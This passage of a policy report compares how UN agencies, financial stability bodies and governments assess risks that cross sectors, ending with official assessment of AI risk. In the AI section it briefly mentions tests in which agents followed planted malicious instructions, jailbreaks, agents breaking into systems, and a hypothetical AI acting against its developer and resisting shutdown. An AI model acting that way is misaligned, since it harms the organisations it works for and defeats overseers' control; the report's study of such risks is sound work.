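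The Group had separate teams for food, energy and finance, and it combined their results country by country. A food agency working alone could have counted the countries that relied on Black Sea wheat. The Group could also find the countries that faced expensive grain, expensive fuel and unpayable debts at the same time, and so had no easy way to pay for any of them. Most of the data on prices, trade and debt was already public or held by the agencies, so the Group could do this without asking governments to reveal anything secret.

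The Group's assessment was more closely linked to a decision than the British, Dutch or American ones, because Grynspan, who coordinated it, also took part in negotiations. In July 2022 Russia and Ukraine each signed an agreement with Turkey and the UN to let Ukrainian grain leave through the Black Sea, and Grynspan helped negotiate a parallel arrangement on Russian food and fertiliser. Ships carried almost 33 million tonnes of food under the grain deal before Russia withdrew a year later. The Group can't take all the credit, because Turkey had its own reasons to mediate and Ukraine needed the income.

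### A survey of global risks

The UN's next attempt was broader and covered risks that had not yet become crises. Its *UN Global risk report 2024* (2025) is based on a survey of more than 1,100 people in governments, business, universities and civil society across 136 countries. The UN ran the survey with a research institute at the National University of Singapore that studies how the public understands risk (United Nations, 2024).

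To choose the risks, the researchers reviewed more than 40 existing risk reports and collected over 100 candidates. They sorted these into social, technological, economic, environmental and political categories and narrowed the list to 28. The United Nations defined a global risk as one that would have a "significant negative impact on a large portion of humanity and ecosystems". The definition has no numerical threshold, so it can include events far smaller than a global catastrophe.

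Respondents judged how important each risk was and how well prepared international institutions were for it. The report uses the term "global vulnerabilities" for important risks that these institutions are poorly prepared for. IISD, a sustainable development research institute, counts 11, in four groups. Misinformation and disinformation stood out, partly because they can inflame tensions between countries and make other crises harder to manage.

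The survey also asked how the risks affect each other. Respondents widely agreed that the risks are connected, and the report concludes that international institutions are not organised to reflect this. Twenty-eight risks form 378 pairs, so a survey is an easy way to choose which to study closely. But it measures opinion, and has some of the same faults as the World Economic Forum's survey. For example, respondents might link disinformation with war because they have read about both in the same articles, whether or not one affects the other.

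The UN avoided the problem of data from states by asking individuals about the world as a whole. No government had to report on its own weaknesses, and an average of eight respondents per country is too few to compare countries. As a result, the report doesn't show which countries would run out of grain or power first. The Global Crisis Response Group could at least count how many countries were severely exposed to the 2022 crisis.

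The UN had planned to publish the report before its Summit of the Future in September 2024, where governments were to agree on how to handle global shocks. The UN published it in July 2025, ten months after the summit.

### The Emergency Platform

A main question at that summit was whether the UN should be able to respond to a crisis like that of 2022 without improvising. Guterres had proposed an Emergency Platform in 2021, and in March 2023 he published a policy brief on how it would work. The Platform would be a set of procedures agreed in advance, with no permanent staff or building. If a shock hit several sectors and a large part of the world, the Secretary-General would consult governments and then convene states, UN agencies, development banks, companies and others for a limited time. The brief's examples of such shocks included a pandemic, a major cyber attack, a disaster in space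 and a disruption of world trade.

Some governments, including several developing countries, feared for their sovereignty. They did not want an appointed official to decide what counts as a global emergency, especially if the decision brought outside pressure on the country where the emergency began. They also thought the Platform might bypass bodies where states vote, or repeat the work of existing agencies such as the World Health Organization. Guterres replied that the Platform would respect sovereignty and have no power to give orders. His reply addresses the legal objection better than the political one, because a government can come under heavy pressure from a meeting that has no formal power over it.

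Governments adopted the Pact for the Future on 22 September 2024. They kept the idea of a "complex global shock" that affects several sectors, and confirmed that the Secretary-General may bring states together and coordinate the UN's response. They left out any mention of the Emergency Platform by name, and instead asked the Secretary-General to consider ways to strengthen the response within his existing authority and in consultation with them. The Pact requires respect for national ownership and consent. Under its terms, an armed conflict is not by itself a complex global shock, although its effects may spread across sectors.

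Russia and a few allies proposed a last-minute amendment stating that the UN must not intervene in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The General Assembly voted 143 to 7 not to consider it.

Guterres needed no new authority to create the 2022 group, so a Secretary-General can presumably create another. But the UN lost the chance to agree in advance on who takes part, what they contribute and how quickly they start, so a future group would have to settle these questions while prices were already rising.

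### Hazards that can escalate

Separately from these negotiations, the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council, a federation of scientific organisations, published *Hazards with Escalation Potential* in 2023. The report examines which of the 302 hazards in a catalogue they had already agreed on could grow into a global or existential catastrophe, and what drives the escalation.

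A crop disease, for example, might destroy a tenth of one country's wheat. This would become a much larger crisis if exporters then banned sales abroad and importers had no other supplier. Governments may not be able to prevent the disease, but they can agree beforehand not to ban exports. A shared catalogue is also easy for states to accept, since it describes hazards without assessing any country's defences, and each government works out its own exposure.

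One proposal would have a national systemic risk officer in each country collect information from ministries on how risks are linked, check it for conflicts and exchange findings with officers abroad. This could reduce the secrecy problem, because officers could share the figures their neighbours need for their own assessments without revealing sensitive details. For example, an officer could tell neighbouring countries that a one-third cut in gas supplies would stop fertiliser exports within a week, but not name the factories or say how much gas the country has stored.

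Like the chief risk officer proposed in Britain, such an official would depend on the goodwill of ministries. Small states may struggle to find someone with time for the post. A government that doesn't want to share its weaknesses can tell its officer not to. The exchange would probably have to start among a few countries that already trust each other, such as the Nordic states, before it could become global.

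### Temporary and standing units

Unlike most permanent units, the 2022 group knew which sectors mattered when it first met, because the war had already shown them. It could therefore start with food, energy and finance and ignore other sectors. Senior people attended because the crisis dominated the news, and member states had no permanent office to fund or resent.

But a temporary unit starts work only after a crisis has begun. The Group published its first findings 48 days after the invasion, when food, oil and gas prices had already risen steeply. The Hormuz crisis of 2026 moved faster, with European gas prices jumping in less time than the UN had taken to announce the Group in 2022. A temporary unit can help poor countries borrow or find other suppliers after such a shock, but it can't warn them a year earlier that their fuel and fertiliser come through the same strait.

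A standing unit could give that warning, keep data, contacts and models from one crisis to the next, and have time to check its forecasts. But it would have to guess which links will matter, and in quiet years governments may send junior officials to its meetings or cut its budget. The EU's unfinished assessment also shows that an exercise meant to cover every sector and hazard can take so long that the crises it was meant to anticipate happen first.

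A few permanent analysts could maintain the figures on trade, debt and energy, and a larger group could use them from the first day of a crisis. The UN's permanent analysts would not need national secrets, because much of what the 2022 group used was public. The EU would need more information from its members, at least for risks such as sabotage, because intelligence services and infrastructure companies hold the useful evidence.

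## Financial stability bodies: cross-sector assessment with legal powers

After the 2008 financial crisis, legislators gave financial authorities a right to information and a procedure for requiring a response to warnings, both of which the EU and UN units mostly lack. Before the crisis, supervisors mainly checked whether each bank or insurer was sound on its own, although much of the danger lay in the links between firms.

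Suppose ten funds each plan to raise £100 million in an emergency by selling bonds. A supervisor who checks them one at a time will approve all ten plans. If the emergency hits every fund in the same week and buyers want only £400 million of bonds, the funds can sell the other £600 million only at much lower prices, which also hurts everyone else who holds the same bonds.

In Britain, three authorities shared financial oversight, and none was responsible for risks to the system as a whole. In the EU, each country ran its own financial supervision, although many banks operated across borders. The European Commission (2009) therefore took up a proposal for a European Systemic Risk Board from a group chaired by Jacques de Larosière, a former head of the International Monetary Fund. The United States and Britain created their own bodies, with different powers.

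### The European Board: follow or explain

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) set up the Board in Frankfurt under the president of the European Central Bank (ECB). The Board's task is to find risks to the financial system that could seriously harm the wider economy. Members may not work in the financial industry or a central government, or take instructions from either.

When the Board finds a significant risk, it can issue a warning or a recommendation. A recommendation has a deadline and can go to a government, a supervisor, the ECB or the Commission, among others. The recipient must tell the Board, the European Parliament, the Commission and the Council what it has done, or justify doing nothing. If the Board finds the justification inadequate, it informs the Parliament and the Council. If the recommendation was public, the Parliament can also call the Board's chair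 to a hearing. The Board can't fine anyone or overrule a national authority.

National authorities also strongly influence what the Board recommends. Central bank governors or other representatives of the 27 member states hold 27 of the Board's 37 votes. A recommendation needs two thirds of the votes cast, so 13 national members can block one even if everyone else supports it. This influence probably makes recommendations more realistic, but it may also stop the Board from criticising a practice that many countries share.

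The Board must check existing statistics before it asks the three EU supervisory authorities for data, normally as combined figures that don't identify individual firms. If the data don't arrive in time, it can ask central banks and national supervisors, and finally the government concerned. To see one firm's data, it has to explain why that firm matters to the whole system. The supervisory authority can ask once for a better explanation, but after that whoever holds the data must provide them.

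### The American Council: data by subpoena

In 2010 Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which the Treasury Secretary chairs. Its members include the heads of the Federal Reserve and of the agencies that oversee banks, securities, derivatives and credit unions. Its strongest power is to designate financial companies that are not banks, such as insurers, for Federal Reserve supervision if they could threaten the country's financial stability.

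Under Title 12 of the U.S. Code, the Council may request any data it needs from its member agencies and from the Office of Financial Research. Congress created the Office to do the Council's research and gave it unusually strong powers to collect information. The Office can require reports from any financial company to assess whether the company, or a market it trades in, threatens financial stability. It must consult the company's regulator first and use existing data where it can. If the company refuses to report, the Office's director can issue a subpoena, and a court can punish continued refusal as contempt.

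The Office can also standardise the data. Two agencies that record the same loan differently can't add up how much a fund owes. If a member agency hasn't adopted the Office's formats within three years, the Office may apply them itself to the firms that the agency oversees.

The director testifies to Congress every year, and no other official may demand to see or approve the testimony beforehand. None of the national risk units in Britain, the Netherlands or Singapore has a comparable protection for unwelcome findings.

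### The British Committee: binding directions

The *Financial Services Act 2012* created the Financial Policy Committee at the Bank of England, Britain's central bank. The original members were the Bank's governor, deputy governors and head of financial stability analysis, the chief executive of the Financial Conduct Authority, four people chosen by the finance minister, and a Treasury representative.

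The Committee can direct two regulators, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), to impose a measure on a whole class of firms. The regulators must comply as soon as reasonably practicable. But the Committee can use only the types of measure that the Treasury has listed in an order, and both houses of Parliament must normally approve the order first. One order lets the Committee make banks hold extra capital against lending on property and lending to other financial firms, according to its *Explanatory Note*. Another added the power to limit mortgages for landlords, according to HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Bank of England Act 1998 (Macro-prudential Measures) Order* (2016).

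The Committee can't direct a regulator to do anything the regulator has no power to do, or single out one firm. For anything beyond the listed measures, it can make recommendations. If the Committee asks, the two regulators must follow a recommendation or explain why they haven't. It can also make recommendations to anyone else, but they don't have to reply. The Bank must publish a record of each meeting within six weeks, including any regulator's explanation for not following a recommendation.

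The Act also limits the Committee's independence. The Treasury tells the Committee the government's economic policy every year, and the Committee must support that policy as far as financial stability allows. It must estimate the costs and benefits of its directions where practicable, and it may not do serious, lasting damage to the financial sector's ability to help the economy grow.

### A two-week market shock

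A stress test estimates how firms or systems would fare in a specified severe scenario. Regulators had long tested banks this way, usually one sector at a time. In its system-wide exploratory scenario, the Bank of England (2024) instead asked about 50 banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses how they would react to the same shock. The Bank said the exercise was the first of its kind in the world.

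In the scenario, geopolitical tensions suddenly escalate. Over ten working days, interest rates on British government bonds (gilts) rise by 1.15 percentage points, and the extra interest that investors demand from companies rises by 1.3 points. The rise in gilt rates is slightly smaller than in Britain's 2022 pension-fund crisis, and the rise for companies is about the same as at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, but here both happen together. A medium-sized hedge fund collapses, and ratings agencies downgrade the UK.

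The Bank of England's *System-wide exploratory scenario* dates the first round to November 2023. In that round, each firm modelled its losses day by day and reported what it would buy, sell or borrow. The Bank then added up the answers and scaled them to cover firms that had not taken part.

The first effect was margin calls, which are demands for more cash or collateral. Many investors face these calls when interest rates rise because they have borrowed money or hold contracts that lose value. The calls came to about £94 billion, nearly all of it owed by pension schemes, insurers and the funds that manage pension schemes' interest-rate risk. These investors met most of the calls by pledging bonds they already owned, so they didn't have to sell much at first.

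To rebuild their reserves, the funds that manage interest-rate risk asked pension schemes for £16.5 billion. Many schemes raised their share by selling assets from lists agreed in advance, and corporate bonds were often high on those lists. Insurers and banks wanted to sell corporate bonds at the same time, for their own reasons.

The gilt market withstood the pressure. Investors sold about £4.7 billion of gilts, compared with £38 billion in the first three weeks of the 2022 crisis, and banks and hedge funds bought them. But the sales used up 70% of what banks were willing to take at those prices, and another £0.5 billion of long-term gilts would have used up the rest.

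The sterling corporate bond market failed. Holders wanted to sell roughly £7.5 billion of bonds, but banks would take about £4 billion, and most of that depended on five banks. About £3 billion of sell orders had no buyer.

Regulators had made pension funds hold larger reserves after 2022 to protect the gilt market, and those reserves worked. But the rush to rebuild them added to the selling of corporate bonds, which shifted some of the pressure to that market. A test of pension funds alone would have correctly shown that they could pay their margin calls, but it would have missed the effect on companies' borrowing.

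### What the second round added

In the second round, the Bank and other regulators met the firms, told them what their combined answers implied, and made the scenario more severe to match. In the revised scenario, corporate bonds were cheaper, loans were harder to get, and contracts for hedging against interest-rate changes were less available. The firms then reconsidered their plans.

An ordinary stress test fixes prices and checks whether each firm survives. It can't show whether falling prices would attract buyers and end the sell-off, or force more firms to sell. The second round tested both possibilities. Sellers reduced their orders by only £0.2 billion, because many needed the cash or were following fixed lists. Some insurers and pension schemes bought bonds in the second week. Most banks said they would buy at least 20% less, but a few said they would buy as much as before or more,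 so the total fell only slightly. About £2 billion of sell orders still had no buyer.

The Bank found no sign of a spiral in which falling corporate bond prices cause further margin calls and more sales. Such a spiral drove the 2022 gilt crisis and requires a faster response than a shortage of buyers does.

Comparing the answers also exposed plans that couldn't all work. More than half of the fund managers were counting on meeting at least some urgent needs by borrowing more from banks through repo, a short-term loan secured on bonds. But over a third of those managers had at least one fund to which no participating bank would have lent more. The banks could afford to lend, but each worried about which client might fail next. This caution was sensible for each bank, but it left funds without money they had planned to use.

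The Bank also asked banks which borrowers they would cut off if they had to reduce repo lending by 15%. Based on their answers, hedge funds would have lost repo funding equal to about 30% of their borrowing against gilts. A regulator who looked only at the hedge funds could not have known this.

The numbers may be unreliable for three reasons. Firms reported what they thought they would do, but managers in a real panic may be more cautious. The sample favoured large firms, which banks are most likely to keep lending to. The scenario ended after two weeks, before banks would have known how many ordinary borrowers could no longer repay.

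The results also went out of date quickly. The exercise used firms' positions from October 2023, when hedge funds were lending more cash in the gilt repo market than they borrowed. By November 2024 they were borrowing about £50 billion more than they lent. The Bank estimated that a 10% cut in repo lending to hedge funds could now cause as much as £5 billion of extra gilt sales, more than doubling the total in the exercise. Banks might then have had no capacity left to buy gilts. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2024), the Committee welcomed a commitment to update the findings periodically. The Bank plans to do more of this updating with its own models, which would take fewer resources than questioning 50 firms each time but might not capture changes in how the firms behave.

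### The crisis of 2022

The pension-fund crisis began in September 2022, almost ten years after the Committee's founding law. Many British pension schemes protect themselves against falling interest rates through liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which often buy gilts with borrowed money. When gilt prices fell sharply that month, lenders demanded more collateral. LDI funds and pension schemes sold gilts to raise it, which pushed prices down further and led to more demands.

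The Committee exists to find links like this. It is unclear how much of the danger its members had seen beforehand, but LDI funds did not have large enough reserves when the shock came. The Committee recommended only after the shock that they hold enough collateral to survive a rise in interest rates of about 2.5 percentage points.

The Committee could not have ordered the new standard itself, because its power of direction doesn't extend to the Pensions Regulator. The standard took effect through that regulator's guidance and through requirements in Ireland and Luxembourg. Pension liabilities hedged through LDI fell from about £1.4 trillion at the end of 2021 to £600 billion two years later, and the funds borrowed much less. A recommendation seems to have been enough once everyone had seen the damage. Persuading pension schemes to give up cheap borrowing in 2021, when nothing had gone wrong,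 would have been harder.

### Compliance and political reversals

The European Board can check what happens to its recommendations because every recipient has to report back. It is unclear how often recipients do what the Board asks, or how much they change as a result. A high compliance rate would prove little by itself, since the Board could reach one by recommending what national authorities already planned to do. It would be more informative to count cases in which an authority first refused and later agreed.

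In the United States, the rules for using the Council's strongest power have changed with the government. In 2019 the Council said it would deal with risky activities across a market before it designated any single company. It revised that guidance in 2023. In March 2026 it proposed restoring several elements of the 2019 version, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FSOC proposes new guidelines for determining nonbank risks to financial stability* (2026).

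Under the proposal, the Council would designate a company only if rules on activities couldn't deal with the risk. It would first estimate how likely the company was to get into serious trouble and assess whether the benefits of designation justified the costs. The company would get time to fix the problem. The MortgagePoint's *Treasury Council Issues Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Designations* (2026) reported that the members voted unanimously for the proposal.

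The Council has good reason to start with activities. No single LDI fund caused the British crisis, and supervising the largest one more closely would not have stopped the others from selling. But the approach is poorly suited to a company whose own failure would do the damage. Before using a power that Congress created for such cases, the Council would have to estimate the chance of a rare event, persuade other regulators to act and wait for the company to respond.

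In July 2026 the Council was still working on the final guidance, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of that month's meeting. Its members had also heard about supply chains, the work of its AI group and an exercise on geopolitical risk, so its interests now extend well beyond banks. At its September meeting, the Council approved a $9.3 million budget for fiscal year 2027 and judged the financial system resilient, according to *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026).

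A president appoints most of the Council's voting members, and the Treasury Secretary leads it, so the same law could produce an active Council under one president and a reluctant one under the next. A single election would affect the European Board less because its members come from 27 countries.

Under amendments that EU legislators adopted in October 2025, the Board must share the data it collects with other financial authorities that have a legal right to the same information, so that firms don't have to report it twice. By November 2027 it must also tell the Commission which laws still prevent it from sharing data. Legislators had earlier asked the Commission to report by the end of 2024 on whether the Board's mission or organisation needed a review, and to consider alternatives to the current model.

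### What other fields could copy

Financial risk assessors have three advantages that those who assess most catastrophic risks lack. They can measure nearly everything in money, so the Bank could subtract the bonds that buyers wanted from those that sellers offered. Most of the important firms already have a regulator. The authorities can also demand data, whereas they can't compel a foreign government to disclose its war plans or anyone to supply the properties of a virus that doesn't exist yet.

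Financial bodies also avoid the hardest part of cross-domain assessment. The Bank treated the geopolitical crisis as given and examined how markets would respond. It didn't estimate how likely the crisis was or how it would affect gas supplies and food prices.

The two-round method could still work elsewhere, because it needs only a shared resource that people can count. Suppose hospitals, water companies and phone companies each plan to hire 100 generators in a blackout, but suppliers own only 150 in total. The first round would show that they plan to hire twice as many generators as the suppliers have. In the second, the organisers would tell everyone about the shortage and ask what they would do instead. If the water companies then said they would reduce water pressure, the hospitals would have to change their plans too. This would show emergency planners a specific problem to fix, though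 it wouldn't produce a single score for the damage.

A right to data would help most with infrastructure, where Pant and colleagues had to guess many of the links between networks. Parliament could require companies that already have a regulator to share data on those links. It could also copy the European Board's staged requests, so that companies would provide combined figures first and a single site's details only for a stated reason. Staged requests might reassure companies that fear a leak, although an attacker could learn more from a central map of weak points than from a list of loans.

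Binding directions are harder to copy because they rely on the power that financial regulators already have over firms. Where that power is missing, someone would have to create it. Binding directions also raise a democratic objection, because a committee of experts that voters can't remove could raise everyone's bills, for example by requiring longer-lasting backup power for phone masts. As a partial answer based on the British law, Parliament could approve a short list of measures, such as minimum hours of backup power, and let a committee decide when to tighten them.

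Follow-or-explain duties would be the easiest to transfer, because they need neither a common unit nor a new regulator. The Cabinet Office could send both departments one recommendation about gas and food, with a deadline for a joint reply. The reply would have to go to a parliamentary committee that covers both subjects. Otherwise, each department could blame the other before a different committee. Ministers could still refuse to act, but they would have to explain why in writing by the deadline.

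## What official bodies now assess about AI

Like the Bank of England's market exercise, most official assessments of AI cover only part of a larger problem. One body tests what a model can do, another studies how many banks rely on it, and a third watches for attackers who use it.

### What a model can do

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests advanced AI systems and advises on their risks. In December 2025 the Institute reported that the models it tested could complete about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. Its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, concentrates on cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. In 2025 it tested AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. Agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average 12 times as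 likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that the testers had planted in their work.

A US executive order of June 2026 covers testing of AI models before their release, but companies take part voluntarily, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in the Egyptian press.

A test score is only one part of a risk estimate. If a model can complete half of a set of hacking tasks, a government still needs to know how many water companies run vulnerable software, whether they share a supplier, and how long hospitals could manage without running water. The people who test models have no special knowledge of these subjects.

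### Many firms and few suppliers

Financial authorities want to know what happens when many firms use the same AI. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of financial firms said they already used AI. When firms named their model suppliers, the three most common made up 44% of the answers.

If a large supplier fails, many firms lose the service on the same day. Even if it keeps working, firms whose models learned from similar data may all sell the same bonds at once, like the ten funds whose emergency plans each looked sound to a supervisor. Both problems have a common cause, and the Bank can study them because it can get data from the firms.

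The Bank's responsibility ends with the financial system. A hospital may rent the same model as a bank, but the Bank doesn't have to assess how an outage would affect patients. Cloud computing already poses this problem. A witness told a committee of the UK Parliament that moving to the cloud reduces some risks but concentrates others, because many organisations then depend on the same services.

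### Attacks on infrastructure

Cyber agencies study how AI changes attacks and how quickly defenders have to respond. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in 2025 that attackers were exploiting newly published software flaws within days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten that time further.

The White House announced in July 2026 that it would bring AI developers together with companies that provide essential services, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). They are to share information about flaws that advanced AI finds and coordinate their responses. This should help because a developer's model may find a software flaw that only a hospital or an energy company can fix. But companies share such information partly because a 2015 law protects them from claims under surveillance rules. As of mid-November,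 that law was due to expire in December, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

This work mostly assumes an attacker. An agency that looks for break-ins could easily miss the problem if a model gave hundreds of utilities the same bad maintenance advice.

### Summaries of the evidence

The International AI Safety Report comes from one of two international groups that review research on AI as a whole. The report, whose second edition came out in February 2026, is the work of more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It found that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. A fault in one popular system could therefore affect many countries at once. The report summarises evidence for governments but doesn't recommend policies or estimate the risk to any particular country.

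The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025. The panel must publish a summary of the evidence every year. Its mandate covers only non-military uses of AI, so the panel can examine AI's effects on jobs and energy but not a military crisis that might disrupt both.

### AI in the British risk assessments

The UK government treats AI mainly as a chronic risk. The AI entry in its Chronic Risks Analysis, published in July 2025, covers crime, weapons, jobs, inequality, energy use and the loss of tax revenue if fewer people work. According to the entry, the computing power used to train models doubles every three to four months, which means it grows 8 to 16 times in a year. But the government has promised the next edition only before the end of this Parliament, which could be as late as 2029. Until then, departments that have to show how AI worsens their own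 risks will be using the 2025 entry.

A diagram in the entry shows seven examples of links from AI to other risks. Five lead to other chronic risks: organised crime, fraud, disinformation, harm to vulnerable people, and the dominance of a few technology companies. The other two lead to acute events, namely cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. None leads to a power failure or a financial crisis, although the text includes a warning that AI could increase energy use.

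The entry on dominant technology companies has its own diagram, with a link to a cyber attack on a British retail bank. A reader could combine the two diagrams to trace a path from AI, through concentrated ownership, to the attack. But neither shows how strong the links are, so the reader couldn't tell whether this path matters more than any other.

Officials also mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to interact. They recommend that organisations choose several chronic risks, perhaps at random, and imagine how these might combine over the next 20 years or more. In their example, criminals use AI to design ransomware, companies try to hire more people to defend themselves, and a shortage of skilled workers leaves many companies exposed. However, each organisation does this exercise for itself, and no one has to collect the results.

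Several additions to the July 2026 register concern the systems that AI depends on or might attack. Defence Online (2026) lists cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems, along with a new risk called "digital resilience failure". Some of the new cyber scenarios could in theory cause mass casualties, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. The government also added the risk that data infrastructure could be disrupted without an attack.

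The UK government's entry on digital resilience failure draws on the global IT outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers. In the government's chart, this risk and a national disruption to data infrastructure both appear to have a likelihood of 5–25% and an impact of 4, which means billions of pounds on the economic scale. Planners could use both entries to prepare for the failure of a popular AI service, because the computers would stop working whether or not AI was the cause.

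### An amplifier or a separate entry

There are good reasons to treat AI as an amplifier of other risks. Like climate change, AI is a long-running pressure rather than a single event. Much of the harm would reach people as a blackout, an epidemic or a bank failure, which departments already plan for. RAND's 2024 assessment took much the same view. A separate entry for AI could also cause double counting, since an AI-assisted attack on a water company would belong under both AI and water.

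The register's scores may be too coarse to show AI amplifying other risks. Suppose AI raises the chance of each of ten unrelated emergencies from 10% to 15%. All ten stay in the 5–25% band, so the chart doesn't change. Yet the chance that at least one happens rises from 65% to 80%. Each department could reasonably report that AI had not changed its score, and no one would notice the overall increase.

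The ten estimates could also all be wrong in the same direction. If AI improves faster than officials expect, all ten will be too low. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated how fast AI would improve.

Some AI failures also don't fit under any existing risk. If a model that thousands of organisations relied on suddenly became unusable, the damage would spread across banks, hospitals and local councils. The entry for digital resilience failure comes close to covering this, but it would be a poor fit for an AI system that acted against its developer's instructions and resisted being shut down, because nothing would have stopped working. A separate entry would give such an event a lead department, a worst-case scenario and a better chance of being included in national exercises.

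The main difficulty is choosing the scenario. Britain based its pandemic plans on a single scenario and prepared for the wrong emergency. A scenario about AI might be out of date within a year.

The government could keep AI in its analysis of chronic risks for harms that a department is already responsible for, and also add one or two entries to the risk register for failures that no department is responsible for. The Cabinet Office would still have to work out AI's total effect on the ten emergencies.

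### Three factors that multiply

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) offers one way to think about that total. The Federation is an American think tank that scientists from the wartime atomic bomb project founded in 1945. It held workshops on AI's links to biological, cyber, nuclear and military risks, and more than 300 people took part. The report uses a formula from national security:

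risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat means the people or groups who might cause harm and what they can do. Vulnerability means the weaknesses that let them succeed, and consequence means the damage that follows. AI can increase all three. For example, it could help a criminal write code for an attack, make a power company's control system harder for staff to understand, and leave engineers less time to respond.

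If AI made each of the three factors 20% larger, the risk would rise by 73% (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.73). A specialist who studied only the attackers would report a 20% increase. This is a strong reason for the three kinds of specialist to assess the risk together.

The formula works less well as a calculation because it treats the factors as separate. The report points out that weak oversight of a powerful AI system, which is a vulnerability, could turn the system into a threat. The workshops also concentrated on security, so they are a weaker guide to what happens when AI affects jobs, tax revenue or electricity prices.

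A report by the Federation of American Scientists describes three views of AI's future. In the first, today's AI is overhyped; in the second, it is powerful but manageable; in the third, it is an early step towards systems that people may be unable to control. The report mainly uses the second and third. That choice is reasonable for a study of global risks, although the report's funder, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The same choice would be less reasonable for a finance ministry, because the first view includes the risk that investors have put too much money into AI.

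The report advises policymakers to ask what evidence would change their minds and whether it will arrive in time to act on. It also says agencies need enough expertise to check claims about AI without relying entirely on companies' assurances. Defra was in a similar position over CO2 supplies in 2022.

### The case for resilience

The word "catastrophe" can draw attention away from smaller, more frequent accidents. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that such accidents could decide which countries gain most from AI. He builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in complicated systems such as industrial plants. Perrow argued that when a system has many parts that affect each other quickly, some failures will combine in ways no one foresaw, however good the safety devices are. Companies are now adding AI agents to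 systems of this kind. Jackson cites a Deloitte survey of firms that use AI, in which only one in five said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

Jackson therefore wants governments to judge AI by its net benefit, meaning its benefits minus the cost of accidents, misuse and disruption. Suppose one country adopts advanced AI two years before another, and each gains £100 billion a year from it. The first loses £40 billion a year to accidents and misuse, and the second loses £20 billion. The second country will have caught up in total net benefit eight years after the first started.

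This result depends on the first country's lead staying the same size. If early adoption let that country widen its lead each year, for example by using AI to develop better AI, the second country might never catch up. Jackson's scenarios vary the costs of AI but assume that the benefits are large. He also sets aside most questions about who gains and loses within a country. This omission matters for stability because he warns elsewhere in the paper that enough job losses could lead to a violent backlash.

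Even so, a cross-domain unit could use the argument. A finance ministry that wants growth may not pay for backup systems to prevent a disaster it considers unlikely, but it might pay to keep more of the money it expects AI to bring in.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The United States has set up the body with the widest remit, the Super Intelligence Force. President Trump, who prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", announced it on 4 October 2026, after a summer in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Defense Department and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence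 Force’ On AI*.

Under its charter, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the Force is to examine biological threats and risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services and water. It also has to consider civil liberties and the dangers of too much regulation. Trump said it would consult consumers, religious organisations and infrastructure companies, among others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

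The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, as *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) first reported. It also agreed to commission a risk report from the president's science advisers. The report's three subjects are cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

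The Force then divided its work among three committees, which cover reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement and responsibility. The Department of Labor will handle effects on jobs and the economy, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Labour economists are the right people to study employment, but if AI puts many people out of work in the same year that an AI-assisted attack shuts down a payment system, different offices will analyse the two events. The published plans don't make anyone responsible for connecting them.

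Most of the Force's work so far has concerned information. Michael is developing a system for AI companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and "jailbreaks", in which users get around a model's safeguards. Clayton said in October that the Force was considering making such reports mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The Force's leaders also warned companies that they would not tolerate delays.

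By its 12 November meeting, the Force was putting more emphasis on encouragement. Officials asked agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cyber incidents over the next 12 months, according to the Bloomberg report. That would probably lead to more reports, since companies are more willing to describe a failure if they won't be penalized for it. It could also weaken their incentive to prevent failures.

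The Force's 120 days run out around 12 February 2027 if they began at the first meeting. Under a voluntary agreement they signed in September, AI companies are supposed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. An independent committee that will check their compliance is due to meet by 31 January, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). If it meets that day, the Force will have less than two weeks to use anything the committee learns.

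The White House said it had established the group for 120 days, so the Force is not a standing unit. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that it lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress. Her complaint has some merit, because the financial stability council that Congress created in 2010 still meets and is supported by an office with subpoena power. As of early December, the Force did not appear to have published its own assessment.

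### Questions without an owner

The table lists some questions about AI and who is responsible for answering them. Individual analysts may well have studied the last five, but none of the published remits described above requires anyone to answer them.

| Question | Who has to answer it | Closest existing work |
|---|---|---|
| What can a model do? | AI Security Institute; Center for AI Standards and Innovation | – |
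| Do financial firms rely on the same AI? | Bank of England and other financial authorities | – |
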